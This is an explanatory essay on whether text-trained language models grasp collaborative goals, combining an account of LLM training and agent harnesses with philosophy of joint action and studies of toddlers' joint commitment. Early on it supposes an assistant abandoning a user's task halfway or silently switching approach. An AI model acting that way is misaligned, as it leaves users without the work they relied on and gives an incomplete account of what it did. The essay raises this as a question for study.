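# Do language models trained on text grasp collaborative goals?

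## What does the question mean, and how are language models trained?

A collaborative goal is a goal that two or more people pursue together, each counting on the others to do part of the work. In a simple case, two people are carrying a table across a room when one of them puts down their end and walks off. The other person can't move the table alone, and most people would think they also have grounds for complaint. They expect an explanation, such as "my grip was going" or "that was the doorbell", and will probably ask for one if none comes. If the two had been carrying separate chairs, either could have stopped without saying anything to the other.

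A person can also work on a task with a language model. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. When someone pastes broken code into an assistant, it might reply "let's fix this together", much as one of the table carriers might have said at the start. But the assistant might then drop the job halfway, or switch to a different approach without mentioning it. Does anything in the assistant correspond to a carrier's sense of having let somebody down? What did the two carriers have that the user and the assistant might lack?

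The wording of the reply is weak evidence either way, because assistants routinely talk like this. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, includes instructions for an automated judge to detect assistants talking as if they were human. Under these instructions, a phrase like "our emotions" counts against the assistant, but "Let's figure this out" is classed as normal task-oriented language.

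What the people have is easier to see when something goes wrong. The developmental psychologist Carpenter (2009), in *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?*, lists carrying in a new sofa with a spouse among the small things that only humans do, next to going out to lunch with a friend. If one of the friends at lunch spots someone they would rather eat with, they can't simply get up and go, "at least not without some sort of apology and excuse". Tomasello (2020), in *The moral psychology of obligation*, describes the same pattern from both ends: the person who has been let down protests, and the one at fault apologises, makes excuses or tries to justify what happened. Tomasello traces this to a sense that "we" are acting together and depend on each other. (Philosophers disagree about what exactly makes an activity joint.)

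An assistant can certainly write an apology. To see why that leaves the matter open, it helps to know where the apology comes from.

### How developers make a language model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather an enormous collection of text and cut it into tokens, short strings of characters such as whole words, word fragments or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives an example in which one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then practises guessing each token from the ones before it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

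The whole objective fits on one line, here adapted from *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) with plainer notation:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim D}\left[-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right]$$

For each position *t* in a text *w* of *n* tokens from the collection *D*, the model uses its current internal settings *θ* to assign a probability to the token that actually comes next, given everything before it. The penalty for that token is the negative logarithm of this probability, and the penalty for the text is the average over its tokens. Training adjusts the settings to make this penalty small across the collection. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, about 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred, and zero if the probability was one.

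Suppose the training text contains a story in which Ana lets go of her end of a table, Ben glares at her, and the next word is "Sorry". A model that gave "Sorry" a high probability gets a small penalty. Across many such stories, a model can reduce its penalty by learning that people who let go tend to apologise, and perhaps also when they don't, and to whom. So pretraining can push a model towards quite detailed knowledge of how joint activities go.

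But the model doesn't take part in any joint activity during pretraining. Ana and Ben's story was complete before training began, so the model's predictions can't change what Ben does. If the model gives "Sorry" a tiny probability, its settings shift a little, and the next prediction still starts from the real text. The model has no partner who is waiting for it to do its part or who could walk away. The same is true of the images, audio and video that many current models also process, since a film of two people carrying a table doesn't react to its viewers.

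There is a related gap between the text and the reasons people had for writing it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), which compares how people and language models use language, points out that models have no direct access to the intentions behind communication. They get at those intentions indirectly, because people wrote the texts in order to carry them out. A message that reads "can you grab the other end?" came from somebody who wanted a table moved, and the model gets the message without the table. How much a learner can recover from such traces is a hard question, and nothing in the objective answers it. (People do learn a fair amount about sailing from books.)

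Pretraining produces a text predictor. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would, rather than answer. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant people can use, and developers do this mainly with examples, ratings and tasks.

Supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples, involves the least collaboration of any training stage, though it looks the most collaborative because the examples are often conversations in which an assistant helps a user. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that the model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but from a much smaller and better dataset. The model learns the assistant's part of a conversation that is already written, so its predictions don't change what the user says next.

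In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes responses, human raters label them according to how well they match the behaviour the developers want, and further training makes the preferred sort of response more likely. The model's output now has consequences that depend on another person's reaction, which brings the model closer to the situation of the table carriers. But a rater is still more like an examiner than like someone holding the other end of the table. The rater has no share of the task to do, and if a response breaks off in the middle, the rater gives it a low mark and moves on to the next one.

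When a model is trained on tasks, its reward depends on the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this kind of training for mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Most such tasks involve no one else, so a model that improves at them gets better at working alone. Training involves something like joint activity when the task includes a user, a simulated user or another model whose next move depends on what the model just did. The model can then receive less reward if it leaves its partner unable to continue.

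Whether training rewards a carrier for explaining a pause depends on what the developers measure. If they score only whether the table arrives, a carrier who explains the pause gets the same score as one who doesn't, unless the silence slows the work. "Trained with partners" can therefore describe many different training setups, and we need experiments to find out whether any of them makes models better partners.

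Developers may also describe in writing the kind of partner they want a model to be. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, hope that models like Claude will act "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant" in human flourishing. Anthropic uses the document in training. Some of its guidance describes what a good colleague does without thinking. For example, a user who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them.

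The same document also gives a second picture, which fits a little awkwardly with the first. Users and the businesses that build on Claude are its "principals", the people whose instructions it should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. A removal worker who carries a customer's table also acts on the customer's behalf. The worker can give excellent help, being careful and considerate and giving notice before taking a break, whether or not moving the table is a joint goal of worker and customer.

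### From model to agent

The last step is to let the model act as an AI agent, which here means a language model that works through a job in stages, using tools to search the web, run code, edit files or send messages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code around the model that assembles the prompt, passes the model's output to the tools, feeds the results back in, tracks the state of the job, and repeats the cycle until the job is done. The user typically sets the goal in plain language.

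van Duijn and colleagues sort the uses of such agents into two classes. Some agents assist people, and some interact with other agents, either to get a task done or to simulate human behaviour. In both settings the table case stops being an analogy. An agent that is halfway through a shared piece of work can stop, and a person or another agent can be left with a half-edited program that neither runs nor reverts.

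An agent's behaviour can come from the model or from the harness around it. If an agent comes back to a job after an interruption and picks up exactly where it left off, the model may have worked out what to do from the conversation, or the harness may have pasted the line "current goal: move the table" at the top of every prompt. Likewise, a polite notice that the agent is stopping could come from the model, or from a line of code that sends the same notice whenever the time limit runs out. The difference may not matter to the agent's partner, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the *model* grasps, because a test of an agent tests the model and the harness together.

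### Describing, doing and sharing

"Do language models understand collaboration?" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it are quite often answering different ones.

One meaning of the question is whether a model can describe cooperation. We can test this by asking what a person should do if they need to put down their end of a table, and checking whether the model mentions warning the other carrier first. Much of this ability depends on theory of mind, which Keller and Eisenmann define as the ability to track the mental states of others. For example, if one carrier is walking backwards towards a step they can't see, the other needs to notice the step and realise that their partner doesn't know about it.

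Another is whether a model can *cooperate*, for example by calling out "step!" in time if it were one of the carriers. A person or a model can describe the right move and still not make it. A rock-paper-scissors player, for instance, might notice that the opponent always plays rock, say so, and keep picking moves at random. *Position* (2024), a critique of the standard theory-of-mind tests for language models, distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, which this player shows by predicting the opponent, from *functional* theory of mind, which the player would show by adapting to that opponent. Literal theory of mind can be enough when people only want advice and will make the decisions themselves. But when a system will act on its own, *Position* argues, good predictions don't reliably indicate how it will perform, so functional theory of mind needs its own test.

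Another question is whether a model holds the goal as *shared*. Smooth cooperation is not enough for this. Carpenter, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, observes that two people's plans can mesh throughout without the two having a shared goal. They also have to intend to do the thing together, and to know this together. People can also share a goal and still cooperate badly, as when two friends carrying a table misjudge the stairs and drop it.

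"Know this together" refers to common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners hold mutually and can therefore rely on. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give the example of two pianists, Alan and Barbara, who need a great deal of common ground before they can begin a Mozart duet, starting with which duet they are about to play. Common ground requires each partner to be able to count on the other having it too, whereas theory of mind can be one-sided, as when a poker player infers what an opponent is trying to hide.

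Sharing is also the hardest of the three to test, since someone who merely needs a partner will do many of the same things as someone who shares a goal with one. Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012), in *Collaborative partner or social tool?*, raise this problem about young children. When an adult partner stops playing, a child may try to bring the adult back because they were doing something together. Or the child may just want the toy to move and have noticed that this takes an adult, in which case the child is using the adult as a "social tool".

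It is also unclear whether language models can be said to have goals at all. On one view, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has goals if treating it as having them lets people predict its actions reliably. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Because models learn to mimic human behaviour, text that reads like the pursuit of a goal could be part of the mimicry, so the paper looks for a state inside the model that functions as a goal. Such a state should form before the action starts, guide the same action in different surroundings, and last until the action is complete.

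That seems like a sensible thing to look for, but it is a standard for having a goal, and a carrier who sees their partner only as a means of moving the table would easily meet it. Evidence of sharing a goal has to come from situations in which the two attitudes lead to different behaviour. If the table is too heavy for one person, a carrier who shares the goal and one who only wants the table by the window will both call a partner back. If it is light enough to carry alone, the second carrier can move it without the partner.

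## What makes an activity joint?

Two people can make all the movements of a joint activity without doing anything together. In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), John Searle imagines people sitting around a park who run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet whose choreography has them converge on the shelter. The dancers are doing something together, whereas in the rain each person was just trying to stay dry.

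Since the movements are the same, the difference must lie in what the people have in mind. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and what we should look for in a language model depends on the answer. Much of the argument starts from the accounts of Searle, Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert.

### An intention that starts with "we"

Searle thinks that running to the shelter jointly takes more than each dancer intending to run there and believing that the others intend to as well. He imagines business school graduates who all believe that they will serve humanity best by pursuing their own interests. Each sets out to get rich, expects the others to do the same, and expects humanity to benefit. They aren't cooperating, but they would be if they had made a pact on graduation day to help humanity in this way, even if each of them then did exactly the same things.

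Searle concludes that "we intend" is a basic kind of intention that can't be reduced to "I intend" plus beliefs about other people. When two cooks make hollandaise sauce together, one pouring while the other stirs, the stirrer's intention is roughly "I am stirring as part of our making the sauce". If each cook merely takes advantage of what the other happens to be doing, the sauce may turn out fine, but they haven't made it together.

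Searle rejects group minds, though this can sound like a belief in them. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, sets out two constraints that Searle puts on any account: all consciousness is in individual minds, and what a person intends can't depend on whether that person is right about what is going on. So a cook could have a we-intention while badly mistaken about the other cook, or even if there is no other cook. One party's we-intention therefore can't make an activity joint by itself.

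Ludwig accepts both constraints but doubts that joint activity requires a special kind of intention. An ordinary intention might be enough if it had unusual content, such as "I intend that we make the sauce". Bratman's account is the most developed attempt to explain joint activity this way.

### Plans that interlock

*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman 2022) begins with how one person gets things done over time. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month has to buy a plane ticket at some point, can't buy one to Paris for the same dates, and can decide later how to get from the airport. People are under rational pressure to fill in such plans, keep them consistent, and not reopen them without reason. Bratman claims that if two people hold ordinary plans like these, with the right contents and the right links between them, they will normally end up acting together.

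The account has five conditions. Here they are for Alice and Bill, who are going to paint a house:

1. Each intends that *they* paint the house.
2. Each intends that they do it partly because the other intends it too. (With the trip to Boston, this rules out throwing your companion into the trunk of the car.)
3. Each intends that they do it through subplans that mesh, and by responding to each other as they go.
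4. Each one's intention will last, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

Subplans mesh when people can carry them all out, and they needn't be the same. If Alice only cares that the paint is cheap and Bill only cares which shop it comes from, they can buy cheap paint at the shop Bill prefers. But if Alice wants the whole house red and Bill wants it all blue, their subplans don't mesh. They can still share an intention to paint the house, as long as each of them intends to arrive at plans that mesh. That intention gives them a reason to settle the colour, for example by arguing, tossing a coin, or letting Bill paint the back blue. Bratman considers providing a framework for this sort of bargaining one of the main functions of a shared intention. If instead Alice and Bill each intend to get their own colour whatever the other thinks,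 the house may still get painted, but they won't have painted it cooperatively.

In the 1992 version of the account, commitment to mutual support was a separate feature, alongside mutual responsiveness and commitment to the joint activity (Hoffman, 2003, *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*). In the 2022 version, help follows from the rest of the account. Alice intends that *they* paint the house, so if Bill can't get the ladder up alone, helping him is a means to what she intends. Leaving him to struggle would be irrational in the same way as planning a trip and never buying the ticket.

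The first condition is puzzling because Bill decides what Bill does, so how can Alice intend that they both paint? Bratman's answer relies on the fourth condition. If Alice has good reason to think that Bill will keep going as long as she does, then whether they paint the house is to a fair extent up to her, and the same holds for Bill. The reason might be that painting alone is no fun, that the job takes two people, or that they have promised each other, though only the promise clearly creates an obligation.

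### Who may leave, and who may complain

Gilbert (1990) thinks that what people owe each other is central to joint activity. *Walking Together* describes Jack and Sue walking side by side along a road. Each wants to go on walking next to the other, and each knows that the other wants this. Then Jack carelessly draws ahead. Sue would like to call out, but Gilbert thinks she isn't entitled to tell him off, because he is only being careless about something he himself wants, and perhaps a bit inconsiderate. This would be true even if they had stated their goals out loud ("My goal right now is to go on walking in your company"), since that only gives each of them better evidence about what the other will do. But if they are out on a walk *together*, Sue can tell Jack that he has to slow down, and both will think she is entitled to.

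The step from one situation to the other can be small. Jack asks whether Sue would mind if he joined her, and she says that would be nice. Each has now openly expressed readiness to take on the goal with the other, and Gilbert calls the result a joint commitment. Neither is committed until both have spoken, and then they have a single commitment that they made together. In a pair of promises, by contrast, each person takes on a separate commitment and depends on the other for release.

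Neither Jack nor Sue may simply leave a joint activity, because they committed to it together and it takes both of them to cancel that commitment. If Sue had decided by herself to go for a walk, she could cancel the decision alone. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) gives the case of José and Marta, who are walking to the bank when José announces that he is going back home. Marta may well feel that he should have got her agreement before deciding this.

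The right to rebuke has the same source. Marta co-authored the commitment that determines what José ought to do, so when she demands that he keep walking, she is demanding something that is in a sense hers. This gives her what Gilbert calls standing. A passer-by who sees José stop might be curious, but doesn't have the same standing to say "We are nowhere near the bank!"

Having standing to complain doesn't make complaining a good idea. Marta might do better to ask José what's wrong, and José might be right to go home even if she objects. If his leg gives out, he can just say he has to stop. People can also agree from the start that either of them may leave when they like. Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue, and they walk and talk on the understanding that they'll continue for as long as it suits them both. When Patty says "I'm stopping here", Fred has nothing to complain about.

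Gilbert accepts the rather odd consequence that two people can have a collective goal that neither personally intends to reach. Suppose Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway to the bank, and José secretly plans to complain about his knee, so neither personally intends to get there. On Gilbert's account, getting to the bank is still their collective goal.

### Does acting together create obligations?

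Gilbert argues that Bratman's account leaves out joint commitment. She imagines a customer who wants some human-like creatures built, partly to carry a heavy table up the steps to her house. The customer worries that a creature with Bratman's kind of intentions might get a better idea halfway up the steps and leave, because a person can cancel their own intention at will. Creatures that understand joint commitment would at least know that they can't call off the task alone.

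Bratman has a partial answer, since dropping a plan for no reason is irrational on his account. But that makes quitting a fault in the quitter's planning, and the partner left holding the table probably has a different complaint. Bratman's main reply is that this complaint is often justified but should be explained separately. People who act together commonly make promises, give assurances and lead each other to rely on them, and ordinary moral principles determine what they owe each other as a result. He doubts that acting together always creates obligations. It may not when the activity is a walk of a few steps, when one party has coerced the other, or when the two are torturing someone. The members of a string quartet who have all been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, might insist that they have no obligations to each other. They could still play together, because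 keeping time with each other depends on their intentions and skill.

Gilbert can deal with most of these cases. The obligations she describes aren't moral, so two torturers can have the standing to make demands of each other even though they should neither make those demands nor give in to them. The short walk looks like Patty and Fred's. Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, find such replies plausible, so they construct two cases meant to get around them.

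In one, a shop manager stops two strangers and offers each a $500 gift certificate if together they can fetch four ingredients for an ice cream sundae within twenty seconds. The ingredients are on opposite sides of the shop. The buzzer sounds before the strangers can talk, and each runs to the nearer side, glancing back to check that the other is doing the same. They succeed, and Kopec and Miller take it as clear that they did it together. Yet if one of them had wandered off to do their usual shopping, the other would have had no standing to complain, since nobody had agreed to anything. Readers who feel otherwise may be thinking of the money, so Kopec and Miller suggest replacing the prize with congratulations over the loudspeaker. (Gilbert could perhaps make something of the glance back, which is not so different from a nod.)

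The other case is a stronger objection to Gilbert's account. A wartime government asks for volunteers to build a bridge, and every volunteer is a conscientious objector who has privately decided to sabotage it. They all agree out loud to build the bridge together, then lose equipment and mix the concrete wrongly until the project fails. By Gilbert's criteria they seem to have a joint commitment to build the bridge, because they openly expressed readiness and she doesn't require matching personal intentions. But it would be strange to say that they *intended* to build it. Gilbert could require that people mean what they say when they agree, but Kopec and Miller reply that the volunteers might have been sincere at first and changed their minds later.

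The bridge case shows that an agreement can survive after the intentions behind it have gone, so the volunteers may still owe each other something. The quartet suggests that the reverse can happen too. So how well two agents coordinate and what they think they owe each other need separate tests. A language model might fit its work around a user's very well without grasping why it should tell the user before it stops, or it might apologise appropriately but be bad at the work.

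### Can a toddler do all this?

Bratman's conditions seem demanding for a two-year-old. Each partner must intend that they act by way of the other's intention, and this must be common knowledge between them, which seems to require thoughts about thoughts about thoughts. In *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*, Satne finds a circularity in Michael Tomasello's account, which uses a version of these conditions to explain how cooperation gave rise to distinctively human thinking, although the conditions seem to presuppose much of that thinking. Gilbert's account has a similar problem, because the parties must express their readiness under common knowledge and understand that neither can back out alone.

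Bratman replies that the complicated contents can be tacit. The person may consciously think only "we're doing this", and have dispositions to keep track of the partner and to react with something like "oh darn it!" after letting the partner down. He also says that his conditions are sufficient for acting together but may not be necessary, so toddlers might do so in some other way. This second reply is fair, but if the conditions aren't necessary, we can't conclude that toddlers (or apes, or language models) don't act jointly because they fail to meet them. Gilbert argues that people could go for a walk together without having the concept of a moral duty. That makes her account somewhat less demanding, though it still requires common knowledge.

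The philosopher Stephen Butterfill prefers to start with a simpler account. Roughly, two agents share a goal if both agents' actions are directed at one outcome, each expects the other to act towards it, and each expects it to result from what they both do. For example, if a box opens only when someone pulls a handle at each end, a toddler would qualify by pulling one handle, expecting an adult to pull the other, and expecting the lid to come off as a result. The toddler doesn't need any view about what the adult thinks the toddler intends.

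Satne sketches an even less intellectually demanding starting point, in which individuals conform to what those around them do, follow others' lead, and pick up on approval and disapproval, without representing anyone's mental states.

Undemanding accounts include cases that the others were designed to exclude. Searle's opportunistic cooks could share a goal in Butterfill's sense if each is counting on the other to continue. A table carrier could also share a goal with a partner they regard as a sort of trolley. Such accounts may be adequate for explaining how joint action begins in infancy, but they don't distinguish a partner from a tool.

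### A "we" that each agent imagines

*Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Gao and colleagues, 2021) turns some of this philosophy into a working model. It starts with an ideal case of cooperation, in which one central agent called "We" directs everybody. Because no such agent exists, each real agent imagines one, works out what it would want, and does its own part. This takes Gilbert's phrase about pursuing a goal "as a body" almost literally.

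Suppose Ana and Ben have picked up a table that could go by the window or against the wall, and they haven't discussed which. Ana's reasoning would run like this:

1. She gives each possible goal *g* a starting probability *P(g)*, say one half for the window and one half for the wall.
2. For each goal, she works out how a single mind in control of both bodies would move them in the present situation *s*. This gives a probability *P(a | s, g)* for any combination *a* of her step and Ben's.
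3. She observes the steps that the two of them actually take, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid s, a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid s, g')\,P(g')}$$

4. She picks a goal according to the new probabilities, plans the best next move for the *pair*, and carries out only her own half of it.
5. She goes back to step 2, with the new probabilities as her starting point.

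Ben does the same. As an invented example, suppose a "We" that wanted the window would produce the steps they just took 80% of the time, and a "We" that wanted the wall would produce them 20% of the time. One such move raises the probability of the window from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Ana and Ben see the same steps, so their separate versions of "We" tend to converge without any talking. If they start off in different directions, neither goal becomes much more probable and they try again. Once their steps agree, each further step strengthens the agreement.

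*Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* tests the idea in a computer game in which a team chases one of several equally good targets. It compares human players, agents using the "imagined We" inference, and agents that learned by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. The humans and the "imagined We" agents could sustain high team performance, but the reward-sharing agents couldn't. Wanting the same thing apparently isn't enough when there are several ways to get it, because the team also has to commit to one target.

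In this work, "joint commitment" mainly means this kind of persistence, which is less than Gilbert means by it. If Ben put down his end and wandered off, the inference above would lead Ana to lower her probability that "we" want the table by the window, but it would give her no reason to be annoyed with him.

### Six marks of joint activity

None of these accounts gives us a way to look inside a partner and find a shared goal. But each implies that partners will tend to behave in certain ways, and an observer can check for those, in a child or in a language model. Six of them are worth following through the evidence:

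1. *Tracking what the partner knows.* Bratman and Gilbert both require the arrangement to be out in the open, and a person who has lost track of what their partner knows can't rely on that. The carrier who calls out "step!" in time shows this mark.
2. *Fitting plans together.* This is Bratman's third condition, and the "imagined We" model is a way of meeting it without talking. Gilbert also expects it, since people can't act as a body with plans that clash.
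3. *Helping the partner with their part.* This was a separate commitment in Bratman's 1992 account, and a consequence of the other conditions in the later one.
4. *Trying to bring back a partner who stops.* Both accounts predict this, for different reasons. On Bratman's, Ana intends that they move the table, and getting Ben to pick up his end again is a means to that. On Gilbert's, she may also *demand* that he do so.
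5. *Giving notice before leaving.* This comes from Gilbert, who in the standard case requires more than notice, namely the partner's agreement. The computer scientists Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, reached something similar when they defined joint commitment in formal logic. In their definition, a team member who privately finds out that the goal is already achieved, or is impossible, can't just stop, and must aim to make sure that the whole team knows.
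6. *Holding the partner to account.* This is Gilbert's standing to rebuke. Bratman allows for it where there has been a promise or something like one, and it has no place in Searle's account or the minimal ones.

If the table is too heavy for one person, Ana might show the first four marks just because she needs Ben. The last two are harder to explain that way, because explaining yourself to a person you no longer need takes effort and often gains you little. But someone might still do it to protect their reputation, or because they have picked up the custom without seeing its point.

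## How do children come to treat a shared task as binding?

By eighteen months, many children can do a simple two-person task with an adult. At about three, they begin to act as if neither partner may leave partway through. Tomasello tries to explain both steps with his theory of how people come to cooperate.

According to Tomasello, babies begin to understand in their first year or so that other people see things and have goals, which other apes also understand to some degree. Babies also want to share feelings, experiences and activities with other people, a motive Tomasello considers uniquely human. From about nine months, this understanding and this motive combine into what he calls joint intentionality. A baby and a parent can look at a dog together, each aware that the other is looking, and before long they can also roll a ball back and forth. Their sense of being a "we" includes only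 the two of them and lasts only as long as the activity.

From about three years, children also take part in collective intentionality, the "we" of a whole group with its conventions and rules. A three-year-old may object when somebody plays a game the wrong way, even if that person never agreed to anything. Tomasello thinks partnerships change at about the same age, because children begin to treat partners as owing things to each other. According to Vasil and Tomasello (2022), children around three also begin to prefer fair shares, especially of things they worked together to get, rather than simply becoming more generous.

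Tomasello also argues that children are born prepared for shared activities, but construct the idea of a shared goal by taking part in them. He follows the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that many abilities begin in interaction with other people before a child can use them alone. When a toddler and an adult open a box with a handle at each end, for example, the toddler has to deal with one goal, two roles and two points of view, and they may swap ends next time. If Tomasello is right, a learner that has only read about such activities might be missing something.

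### Bringing a partner back

To find out whether toddlers see a task as shared, researchers often have the partner stop in the middle. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) did this in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* with sixteen children aged 18 months and sixteen aged 24 months. Each child tried four activities with an adult. Two of the activities produced a toy. In one, the toy was in a tube with a handle at each end, and the tube was too long for a child to hold both handles. In the other, one person had to push up a cylinder while the other person reached in from the opposite side. The remaining two activities were games with no prize, such as making a wooden block jump on a small trampoline that collapsed unless two people held it.

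At set points the adult stopped for fifteen seconds and looked at the child, without responding to anything the child did. Every child tried to get him going again at least once. They pointed at the opening, pushed his handle towards him, or said things like "Man, lift it". The 18-month-olds communicated with him in 60% of the interruptions on average, and the 24-month-olds in 64%. On a stricter measure, which counted only what a child did for most of the fifteen seconds, attempts to bring him back made up 22% of interruptions at 18 months and 38% at 24 months. Otherwise the children mostly waited, tried to do the job alone or lost interest. (Three young chimpanzees in similar tasks never tried to bring their human partner back.)

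This experiment measures re-engagement, the fourth mark of joint activity. It also has the "social tool" problem, since a child might re-engage the adult only because getting the toy takes someone on the other handle. Warneken and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't fully rule this out. But they observed that 30 of the 32 children tried at least once to put the toy back after getting it, which suggests that they wanted another round of the game, for which they needed an adult, and not only the toy.

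In *Collaborative partner or social tool?* (2012), Warneken and colleagues included games in which children of 21 and 27 months didn't physically need the adult. The children tried to re-engage her about as often as when they did need her, so they weren't treating her merely as a device for working the toy. But they may simply have liked having company. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (2025), a study of bonobos and chimpanzees, similarly notes that an ape might enjoy tug-of-war and know it requires a partner without feeling committed to anything. It treats re-engagement as necessary but not sufficient for joint commitment, and recommends the same caution with young children.

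Toddlers also seem to do better with adults than with each other. In an earlier study by Celia Brownell and Michael Carriger, which Warneken and colleagues discuss, pairs of toddlers under 30 months old almost never responded to a breakdown in the task with a gesture or a command. An adult is a more predictable partner than another toddler and mostly sticks to the task, so an 18-month-old's success with an adult may be partly due to the adult.

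### What an agreement adds

If children think of themselves as committed to a shared game, it should matter to them whether anyone agreed to play. Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues tested this in 2009. An adult either invited a child to play and waited for an "okay", or joined the child's game without asking. Later the adult stopped playing. Three-year-olds who had accepted an invitation waited longer and tried harder to bring the adult back than those whose adult had joined without asking. The invitation made no such difference to two-year-olds.

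The same researchers then had a second adult tempt three- and four-year-olds away to a more attractive game. The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025) reports that children of both ages were more likely to show the fifth mark, giving notice before leaving, if they had agreed to play with the first adult. They might look at that adult or hand over the tool they had been using, and sometimes they apologised.

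The children may only have learned manners, since most three-year-olds have been told many times to say goodbye. A general rule like "say something when you leave" doesn't explain why the agreement made a difference, because it applies equally to an adult who joined in uninvited. A narrower rule like "if you said you'd play, say something before you go" would explain it. A child who follows that rule has learned a good part of what a commitment involves, but may not understand that they owe the partner this notice. The experiment can't distinguish a child who only follows the rule from one who also understands why it matters to the partner.

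Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013), in *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, looked at a wider range of behaviour. They gave 36 three-year-olds a large puppet as a playmate. Half the children agreed to do a puzzle together with the puppet, and half did their own puzzle next to it. Then the puppet caused a series of problems:

- On the way to fetch some blocks, it stopped to put its cap back on. In the joint group 67% of the children waited or helped, against 20% in the other group.
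- It knocked over a puzzle. In the joint group 44% of the children started repairing the damage before the experimenter turned round, and nobody in the other group did. But the joint group's puzzle was also the child's own, which is reason enough to pick it up.
- It cheated. Most children in both groups didn't tell on it, and the two groups told equally often.
- It refused to tidy up its share of the blocks. In the joint group 78% of the children tidied up everything, against 50% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

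A second study with 36 more children repeated some of these tests. When Gräfenhain and colleagues pooled the two studies, the tidying result became statistically significant, at 86% against 58%. In the first study, children in the joint group had more often put blocks into the puppet's container as well as their own, as if to give it some credit (72% against 35%), but the second study didn't replicate this (50% against 44%). The groups didn't clearly differ in either study in how many stickers children gave the puppet as its share of a reward.

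The groups were small enough that a few children could change a percentage a lot; the 20% who waited for the puppet were three children out of fifteen. The studies provide reasonable evidence that three-year-olds wait for a partner and take on some of the partner's work, which is the third mark. The evidence that they cover up for a partner or share more fairly with one is much weaker.

Besides agreeing, the child and puppet in the joint group had played three rounds together before anything went wrong, and the puppet had announced "We did a good job!" after each. Winter and Tomasello (2024) note that throughout this line of research, children who made a joint commitment also depended on each other in the task. So either the agreement or the dependence could have produced the difference.

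Kachel and Tomasello (2019) tried to separate the effect of explicitly agreeing to play together from the effect of depending on each other. They put 192 children, aged three and five, into pairs and offered one child in each pair individual rewards for leaving the game. Some pairs had explicitly agreed to play together, some depended on each other without an explicit agreement, and some were only playing side by side. Three-year-olds were more likely to resist the rewards after an explicit agreement than when playing side by side, and those who only depended on each other fell in between. This suggests that depending on each other may create a weak sense of commitment, and that an explicit agreement strengthens it.

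### Carrying on after getting your own reward

A bribe tests whether a child will give something up for a joint activity. Another test is whether she keeps working once she has nothing more to gain, since a child who saw her partner only as a tool would then have no use for the partner. *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals* (Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello, 2012) describes such a test with 48 children, aged two and a half or three and a half, working in pairs. The two children worked an apparatus together, and one got her reward early. The other could get hers only if the first kept working for no further reward.

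Unlike the two-and-a-half-year-olds, the three-and-a-half-year-olds eagerly helped their partners. A second study confirmed that the younger children knew how the task worked, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the apparatus. The older children were also less ready to help in a comparison condition without collaboration. General kindness would apply in both conditions, so it doesn't explain the difference.

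Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence against the social-tool explanation for the third mark, helping the partner with their part, but it doesn't show that the child felt obliged to help. Working with someone may make a child like them more, and children may do more for people they like. Bratman's account also predicts the help without any obligation, if the child's goal was for both of them to get a reward.

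### Complaining about a partner

Obligation should be easier to see when the partner is the one who lets the child down. In *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2018) studied this in 72 pairs of three-year-olds who had agreed to play a game together. The game was called "feeding the elephant", and the aim was to win a marble to feed it with, according to BOLD's article on the study, *Even three-year-olds have a keen sense of fairness*.

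The researchers arranged for one child in each pair to stop playing properly for one of three reasons. According to a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, the child left to get an individual reward, operated the toy badly, or had to quit because the toy broke. The other child's reaction depended on the reason. Children protested, often with some emotion, when their partner left for a reward, and later told on them. They tended to teach a partner who seemed not to know how to play, and when the toy broke, they blamed the toy.

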